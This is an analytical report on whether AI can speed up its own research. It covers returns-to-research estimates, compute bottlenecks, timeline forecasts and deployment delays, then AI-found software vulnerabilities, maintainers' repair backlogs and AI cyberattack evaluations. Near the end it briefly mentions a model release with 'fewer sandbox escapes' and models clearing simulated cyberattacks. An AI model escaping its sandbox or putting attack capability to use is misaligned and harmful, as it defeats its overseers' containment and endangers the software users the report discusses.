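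But models can also do badly when they can measure their results. In Owen and Bye's test, agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time but achieved at most 15% of the gain from a human-devised method. The method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, came from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. This task may have needed a more original idea than TasteVal did. The test was also severe, because a published method has usually been selected from many that people tried, and the comparison used only one such method.

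Together these studies suggest that models are good at improving something once a person has defined the goal and a way to measure it. They are weaker at defining either for themselves, and nobody has shown that they can regularly come up with important new methods.

### How much research gives quick feedback

There seems to be no reliable figure for how much AI research is of each kind. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research, named after O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation. Such a record could also include how long each task takes to produce a trustworthy result.

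Some work gives quick feedback, such as making training code run faster or comparing filters for training data on small models. Choosing which problem to work on does not, and neither does judging whether a gain on a small model will carry over to a large one. A project often includes both kinds. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check, so a fair amount of real work must differ from the benchmarks.

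A laboratory's overall gain depends heavily on how much of its experiment compute goes to work with quick feedback. The table shows how much more the whole laboratory would get from its chips if models used that compute 2.3 times as efficiently as people and people kept directing everything else.

| Share of experiment compute spent on quick-feedback work | Overall gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.13 times |
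| 50% | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 1.8 times |

Even these figures don't account for choosing the wrong problem, which can waste all the compute used on it, however well a model designs the experiments.

The same uncertainty affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the model's median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that efficiency improves as quickly in real research as on their tasks.

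### A test that could settle it

An easy first step would be to have experts attempt the TasteVal tasks whose scores are hidden, and to add more tasks of this kind. If models still did better than the experts, the lack of a score would look like a small obstacle. If the experts did better, quick feedback would explain much of the models' success.

Testing the choice of problems would take longer. An AI developer could give its researchers and its models the same broad aim, such as making the next model better at long tasks, and have each propose ideas. It would test every idea with the same budget, without telling the staff who judge the results where each idea came from. Months later, it would count how many ideas from each group had improved a large model. Because the count would depend on what worked instead of what researchers liked, an unusual idea that looked poor at first could still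 score well.

The test would need many ideas, because most ideas fail. If 20% of the researchers' ideas worked and 10% of the models' did, the developer would need about 200 ideas from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 15% of the models' ideas worked, it would need about 900 from each.

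## Will limited compute and harder ideas stop the feedback?

Even if AI systems chose research projects as well as the best scientists do, new ideas would get harder to find as the field advanced, and the systems would have a limited number of chips to test them on. Economists have modelled both limits to work out whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself.

### When each doubling comes sooner

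Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, those chips can run twice as many copies of the AI, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling takes more work than the last, because developers have used up the easier gains. For example, they can remove duplicated text from their training data only once.

The returns to research, r, tell us which effect is stronger. This number is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. To double efficiency once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. With research going twice as fast, each doubling takes

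2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This is 0.71 for r = 2, 0.89 for r = 1.2 and 1.35 for r = 0.7. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes four months.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 days | 13 months |
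| 1.2 | 6 weeks | 25 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | nearly 5 years | 18 years |

Progress that slows over time can still be fast at first. With r = 0.7, efficiency grows 32-fold in the first 3.3 years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) therefore treats the initial speed-up, when AI takes over the research, as a separate number. If this speed-up made the first doubling five times as fast, every later doubling would also be five times as fast, and ten doublings at r = 0.7 would take about three and a half years.

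### Most estimates are close to the dividing line

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency doubles about 1.33 times a year and research staff about 1.24 times, which gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by the computing needed to run a model at a given level of performance, because that determines how many AI researchers a chip can support. The estimate is based on the falling prices of openly available models that reach a given score on a science test, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Because there were few such models, Tadepalli averaged the result with three estimates of training efficiency.

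Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Eth and Davidson made one for Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and Davidson and Houlden made another for Forethought's later paper. The others are by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025).

| Researchers | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
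| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Only Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. The two Forethought papers also draw heavily on the same earlier estimates, so they are not independent evidence.

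Much of the disagreement is about how fast efficiency is improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of yearly progress in training efficiency that range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of developing a model. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, 1.5-fold progress gives an r of about 0.5, threefold gives 1.3 and tenfold gives 2.7. An r of 0.5 implies that progress would soon fade, while an r of 2.7 implies that it would accelerate very quickly.

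Dividing by staff growth also overstates researchers' contribution, because the gains came partly from having more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on increasing amounts of compute. If so, estimates based on that period may be too high for a future in which only the number of AI researchers grows.

### More AI researchers or better ones

The simple model treats two AI researchers as equal to one who is twice as good. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In this model, progress can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough.

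Efficiency gains alone make AI faster at the tasks it can already do, but it still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the same chips have to run all of them. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each and again compares it with 1. The return is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely limit.

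The capability figure relies on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still had to do 40% of research, two doublings would cut that to about 6%. But this estimate treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard for AI. If models keep struggling with judgment even on short tasks, capability will improve more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

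Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and progress sustained itself in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, because the data are too noisy and describe the past. Progress sustained itself in 0% of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than any other data.

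Cunningham and colleagues use staff reports instead and conclude that the feedback is still too weak. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising. Over ten points, research would have to become four times as productive, but at 9% a point it becomes only 2.4 times as productive. This gap is much smaller than Naam's, who estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Their paper was published in September, before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

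They add that feedback strong enough to sustain itself today might not stay that way. Suppose a model needs two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that kind ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free cuts the total by only half. Some improvements also have a limit. Software that already reaches 50% of a chip's maximum speed can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding.

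### What unlimited researchers could do with the same chips

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, but AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting for chips on which to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If labour L and experiment compute K count equally and both start at 1, research speed is

(½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

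When σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If compute stays at 1, research can speed up by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

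Even a 16-fold limit on the speedup would allow a year's progress in about three weeks. But getting near that limit would take vastly more labour. At σ = 0.8, 10,000 times the labour makes research only about 11 times faster.

Even without a limit, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. At σ = 1 with equal weights, as in Cotra's formula, doubling the number of AI researchers makes research only 1.41 times as fast. Progress then accelerates only if the returns to research exceed 2, and none of the central estimates is that high. With returns of r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take 26% longer than the last. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of two-thirds, which divides the effective returns by about three and brings them below 1.

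### Two estimates that point opposite ways

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from AI companies' spending. If labour and compute can easily replace each other, a company should buy much more compute when wages rise relative to chip prices. They compared wages, chip prices, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

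Their first calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, a company whose wages rose 10% relative to compute prices would use about 28% more compute per employee. Limited compute would not stop the feedback, so r would only have to exceed 1.

Whitfill and Wu then counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. As those models grew, a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of computation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not easily replace experiments with people. This calculation gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

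The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Adding the size of the largest models to the calculation also changed the elasticity, which should not have happened if the first estimate described research correctly.

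The 2026 models do not settle this question. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of the economy, to describe how well research tasks can replace one another. If the same figure also described how well labour and experiment compute can replace each other, research could speed up at most threefold. Cunningham and colleagues say that nobody knows enough to write the right formula for how AI, people and compute combine. They would rather measure directly how much each improvement in AI speeds up research, and they ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their research spending.

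Anthropic's recent experience provides a rough check on the elasticity. Cotra infers from the measured doubling that AI made the company's algorithmic progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and staff say it multiplies their labour about twelvefold. If both are right, the formula with equal weights gives an elasticity of roughly 0.7 to 0.85, which would limit the speed-up to between about 5 and 50 times. Both inputs are doubtful. The true elasticity would be lower if extra chips caused part of Anthropic's speed-up, and higher if ideas have become much harder to find.

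### Getting more from each experiment

The best argument that limited compute won't stop the feedback is that good researchers need fewer chips. They can choose experiments more carefully or try ideas on small models first. Whitfill and Wu point out that if an experiment at a thousandth of full scale gives a reliable answer, the chips needed for one full-scale experiment can test a thousand ideas.

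In the formula, getting twice as much from each chip has the same effect as having twice as many chips. In TasteVal, the best model used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as human experts. If that applied to all AI research, it would raise the limit at σ = 0.5 from 2 to 4.6. But a single efficiency gain raises the limit only once, so for progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn more from each experiment.

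The reply is that some improvements show their value only at large scale, as the transformer did. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that progress in the first stage of training has been about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over four years, this compounds to about fivefold for small models and 39-fold for the largest. A developer that judged its methods only by their effect on small models would have missed most of their value. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing a method at several small sizes and looking for a trend.

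AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company has to divide its supply between running those systems and running their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power companies use to run models for research.

In practice, the number of chips will grow, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe two more kinds of feedback, in which AI helps design better chips and produce more of them. Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback through the wider economy to be slower than feedback through software, but they cite an estimate that the number of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. A compute limit may therefore slow progress without holding it at a fixed level.

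### 2027 or 2047?

The AI Futures Project expects these limits to come too late to prevent very rapid change. In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI able to replace the best human researchers.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Run the project's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
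| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much each index point adds to researchers' productivity | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods extend recent trends without assuming that AI will speed up progress any further, so they could be right even if r is below 1. But they depend heavily on figures from Anthropic, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Feedback matters more for what happens next. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

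The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their method because nobody could say what time horizon would amount to full automation. They preferred to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, but their dates hardly changed. METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single reason for the much earlier dates in November.

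A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave far later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median was 2050. Both dates assume that such AI is developed by 2100, which the superforecasters thought 80% likely.

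The panel considered a broader achievement than automating AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues think that AI's ability to improve algorithms could accelerate without its other abilities doing so. But the definitions explain only part of the difference between the forecasts, because Lifland and colleagues also give early dates for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, a harder test than the panel's. The timing of the surveys does not explain it either, because in August, before METR's report, Kokotajlo already thought there was a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

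The larger disagreement is about how long fast progress will last. The panel's experts expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling every six or seven months. Yet their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters. The 2030 date implies only about one and a quarter more doublings in three years or more. Medians from separate questions may not fit together as one forecast, but these suggest that many of the experts expected a sharp slowdown.

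Recent results suggest that the experts' date is too late. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, METR's November figure of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours. At the current pace, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027. This is good evidence against a slowdown in the next few months but much weaker evidence about 2047, because limited compute or AI's lack of judgment could still slow progress before AI masters every profession.

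### Why a six-week delay might cost three days

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model shows how much forecasts depend on assumptions about feedback. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

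The calculation assumes that the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Staff and existing models can keep improving algorithms, and the next model can use what they find. The company mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given. If that model made research 10% faster, going without it for 42 days would delay progress by about four days. If it made research 50% faster, the delay would be 14 days. The estimate would be too low if progress depends more on large training runs than the calculation assumes, or if the next model is an unusually big improvement.

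Lifland's calculation also covers only the training delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. That would slow the research that Lifland assumes will continue.

Waiting before using each new model for research could have a larger effect, because the delay recurs with every model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, assuming the rule starts in January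 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for artificial superintelligence (ASI). They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that research would continue with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. But they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's.

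## Are flaws found faster than they are repaired?

There are too few people to check and repair the software flaws that AI finds. Public records show how far repairs have fallen behind in open-source software.

### A record year for CVEs

Software makers and researchers published 106,057 CVE entries in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). That is 2.5 times as many as in the same months of 2025, a year that ended with 47,801. The monthly total rose from about 4,300 in January to 17,223 in November. At the end of September, Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported a forecast of 96,000 entries for the year, and the count reached that number by mid-November.

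Growth has slowed from 22% in September to 14% in October and 1% in November. This fits Torvalds' remark that the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked, but one month of data is weak evidence. Epoch AI also dates each flaw by when it was published, so a slowdown in discovery would show up late.

News reports put the total number of CVEs for 2026 above 100,000 on 13 November, although VulnCheck had given a figure of 93,450 four days earlier. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the higher figure, 100,222, also came from VulnCheck. The gap is 6,772, but Epoch AI's average for November implies only about 2,300 new CVEs in four days. VulnCheck probably took the lower figure from older data or used different counting rules. Another tally, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 on the morning of 14 November, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that the total passed 100,000 around 20 November. By all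 of these counts, 2026 had already brought about twice as many CVEs as all of 2025.

The share of the rise that is due to AI is harder to determine. Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck credits AI with most of what the company is seeing, but the documented share is much smaller. According to The Next Web, VulnCheck could attribute 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026. That is 3% of the CVEs Epoch AI counts for those months, and equal to 10% of the increase over the previous half-year. The true share is probably higher, because researchers don't have to say how they found a flaw.

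Assuming that AI caused the whole rise in CVEs since February gives a rough upper limit on its share. At the pace of January and February, there would have been about 47,800 CVEs in eleven months, so AI would account for the remaining 55% of the actual total. For November alone, its share would be 75%. Bressers could therefore be right about recent months even if other causes also contributed.

Publicity may be one cause of the rise in reported flaws. Epoch AI (2026) found that 21 major organisations reported over 3.5 times as many severe flaws in June as in their busiest month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it warns that some of the increase may have come from more people looking for bugs. Counting rules also affect the totals. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, on how the Linux kernel's developers assign CVEs.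 The developers argue that almost any bug in the kernel, the core of the system, could be a vulnerability. They have issued their own CVEs since 2024, so this policy alone can't explain a rise during 2026, but it means that many of the extra bugs AI finds become extra CVEs.

By their official ratings, the new entries are about as severe as the old ones. Organisations rated 48% of CVEs high or critical in January and 46% in November.

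### What happened to 37,966 findings

A CVE count leaves out flaws that are still secret and reports that turned out to be wrong. Anthropic publishes figures on both for the open-source part of Project Glasswing, though people have drawn very different conclusions from them.

By 2 November, Claude models had produced 37,966 findings, which Anthropic (2026) calls candidates because most have had no human review. Six outside security firms review the findings, starting with the most serious. They had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of these without outside review. The maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and patched 629 of the flaws.

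Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of every finding it has reported or plans to report. The ledger lists only 217 findings as fixed, so the repair rate depends on which figures are used to calculate it.

| Calculation | Repair rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked as fixed out of 37,966 findings | 0.6% | Repairs in the public ledger as a share of everything Claude flagged |
| 629 patched out of 37,966 findings | 1.7% | All known repairs as a share of everything Claude flagged |
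| 629 patched out of 5,087 reports | 12% | Known repairs as a share of what maintainers have heard about |

Garrity uses the lowest rate to argue that the project is failing. But maintainers can't repair a flaw nobody has reported to them, so that rate mostly reflects how slowly people review Claude's findings. The 12% rate is a fairer measure of repair. The lower rates matter more to someone worried about attacks, since they also cover unreported flaws.

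The ledger's count of 217 patched flaws and the summary page's count of 629 also imply different trends. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, quotes Garrity as saying that fixes "have stalled", because the ledger gained only 15 between September and November. But in September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's summary page listed 421 patched flaws while the ledger listed 202. The summary page's count has since risen by 208, so repairs continued and the ledger seems to be a poor record of them.

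Even by the higher count, repairs are falling behind. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, by 22 May. In the five months since, the rate has doubled to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic sent out 6.6 reports in that time for every flaw that maintainers patched. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because maintainers can fix a flaw without telling Anthropic, and some reports describe bugs that they have no reason to fix.

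In May, Anthropic said few flaws had been patched partly because the 90-day disclosure period had not ended, according to an article reposted on longform.social. That explanation is weaker now, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws would have been patched after more than five months. Some of the reports may have been duplicates, but several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

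### What "94.2% true positives" means

Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were real. The firms reviewed only 17% of all findings, starting with the most serious, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines the rate broadly, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. The rate is therefore evidence that Claude rarely invents bugs, but not that 94.2% of its findings are useful to maintainers. Of the scanner reports curl received, 91% identified something to fix but only 11% described vulnerabilities.

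The number of duplicates in the ledger jumped from two to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own, so the jump shows that it was slow to notice its own repeats. Garrity took the jump as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, which is partly why he doubts the 94.2%. But Anthropic lists flaws that outsiders already knew about as withdrawn, along with findings it retracted for other reasons, and only 419 findings were withdrawn in total. Garrity has better evidence of the delay he worries about, since he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

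His comparison of severity ratings is also a stronger criticism. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so Claude must have overrated at least 40% of them by the maintainers' standards. Ratings like these do little to help a maintainer with a hundred reports decide which to read first.

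### Repairs that the ledger leaves out

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and fix privately. These repairs could be a large part of the project's benefit. Mozilla, another partner, made 61 security fixes to Firefox in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, according to Cyber Daily (2026). The April figure equals about two-thirds of the 629 patches in Anthropic's count. Mozilla credited the jump to its work with Anthropic and Mythos Preview.

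Cornelißen also runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws in open-source projects. The search has produced 120 reports to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of the flaws. That average of eight reports per project is close to Anthropic's 7.5, so it doesn't explain the difference in repair rates. Cornelißen credits careful checking. Someone verifies each finding and attaches a demonstration before a maintainer sees it. The 15 projects are a small sample and may also have been easier to work with, but the result suggests that maintainers are more likely to patch a flaw if the finder does more of the work.

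### How curl went from false reports to too many good ones

Curl's maintainers first had trouble with worthless reports. Stenberg describes one that named a function that did not exist and invented a crash, with made-up output from a debugging tool. The project had offered payments for vulnerability reports since April 2019 and had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. It stopped the payments on 31 January 2026, and Stenberg said at the time that this was to discourage bad reports.

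Reports then became much better and more numerous. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, dates the start of this "high quality chaos" to about March. By April, reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. In one week that month, the project received seven reports and confirmed one of them, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Many of the reports the team rejected at the time described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

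Mythos found a single vulnerability in curl in May. A wider community effort then found more, and one release fixed 18, the most in any curl release until then. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that one of them dated from March 2001. Stenberg (2026) later counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed during 2026, almost as many as the project had paid for in nearly seven years.

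Stenberg says checking a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Suppose a program crashes when it reads a very long line of text. The crash is an ordinary bug if the line can come only from a settings file on the user's own computer, but an attacker may be able to exploit the crash if a website can send the line. The fix in either case is to check the line's length, but the maintainer has to trace every route by which the text could arrive to know whether users are in danger.

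A well-written report can take longer to check than a bad one. If a report cites an invented function, a maintainer can search for it and reject the report within minutes. But the maintainer has to follow a plausible argument through the code, even if the reported problem turns out to be harmless. If checking took four hours and fixing took one, the April week would have required 28 hours of checking for one hour of repair.

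Reports from AI tools rarely include a fix, and people who run the same tools often report the same flaw. Stenberg lists 28 projects with too many security reports, including Django, git and the Linux kernel. The number of maintainers is not growing nearly as fast as the number of reports.

Curl decided to handle minor flaws in public to bring in more helpers. Over 90% of the reports it received in recent years were below high severity, so the change affects most of its work. Stenberg (2026) explains that the details appear in curl's public code repository at once, but the project adds them to the CVE catalogue only when it releases the fix, perhaps several weeks later. Someone who watches the repository can therefore learn of a flaw well before a company that relies on CVE alerts.

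### Faster patching and its side effects

Large vendors have responded by releasing many more patches. Microsoft's monthly update in July fixed a record 622 flaws, according to Hendrix and Faler. In the spring, an update with 167 fixes had been close to a record. Google Chrome had 378 CVEs by mid-May, compared with 194 in all of 2025.

Others have changed their schedules, as curl did when it brought its October release forward. Canonical is moving to a two-week release cycle for the Ubuntu kernel. It also aims to give users a temporary workaround, where a safe one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public, because a proper patch takes longer to prepare.

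The people who install patches also have more work. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to set patching deadlines by risk, based on whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether an attack can be automated, and how much control it would give an intruder. In the highest-risk cases, agencies have three days to install the patch and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Setting deadlines by risk makes sense because attackers use only a small share of published flaws, but agencies still have to assess each flaw that affects their systems.

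More patches mean more chances to break something, even if vendors test each one as carefully as before. If each patch had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious fault, a batch of 167 would have a 15% chance of containing at least one faulty patch, and a batch of 622 a 46% chance. Both figures would be higher if vendors had less time for testing.

Hurried patching may therefore have contributed to the mid-November outages, which also hit JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency. But Schneier's doubts remain reasonable, since large organisations have outages for many other reasons. The evidence for a link would be much stronger if one of the affected organisations published records showing that a system failed just after an update and recovered when engineers removed it.

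### What automatic patching can do

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that searched open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches without human help. Together, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. A company using only one of the systems would have done worse than this combined result, and planted flaws may be easier to repair than real ones.

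Companies now sell tools that do similar work on their customers' code. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a tool that scans a project on a schedule, writes a patch for each flaw it has validated and prepares the change for review. A person has to approve every patch. This review matters because in METR's study of general bug fixes, maintainers rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

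For a project like curl, writing the patch is the smaller part of the job. In the April week example, instant patches would save one of the 29 hours. A tool would save more time by also supplying a short program that triggers the flaw and a test that fails before the repair and passes after it. The maintainer could then confirm the bug in minutes, but would still have to judge whether it endangers users.

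If patches became reliable and easy enough to produce, maintainers could fix every confirmed bug without first judging whether it was a vulnerability. They would clear their backlogs much faster. But users would receive far more updates without knowing which were urgent, and companies that test each update before installing it would have to work that out themselves.

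## Do attackers gain more than defenders?

A backlog of unrepaired flaws is dangerous only if attackers can exploit it. That depends on whether AI models can build working exploits and whether attackers can get such models. Even if both are true, harm may not have risen. There is strong evidence that models can build exploits, good evidence that attackers have models only months behind the best, and much weaker evidence that harm has risen.

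### What models can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for cybersecurity much as METR does for software, but requires a success rate of 80%. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per task to keep results comparable over time. It says this limit leads it to underestimate what the best models can do, and an attacker could use more tokens.

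The institute estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend. The institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump, partly because the best models were starting to become too capable for its tests to measure.

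The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed all of AISI's simulated attacks. The simulations had no active defenders, so the institute plans harder tests with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and says it is better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). This improvement helps whoever runs the model, so it doesn't favour attackers by itself.

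### How soon attackers get similar models

A company that runs its own model can refuse suspicious requests and close accounts. It can't do this once it publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then run a copy. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the best of these open-weight models it had tested for cyber tasks. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. That put it 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models.

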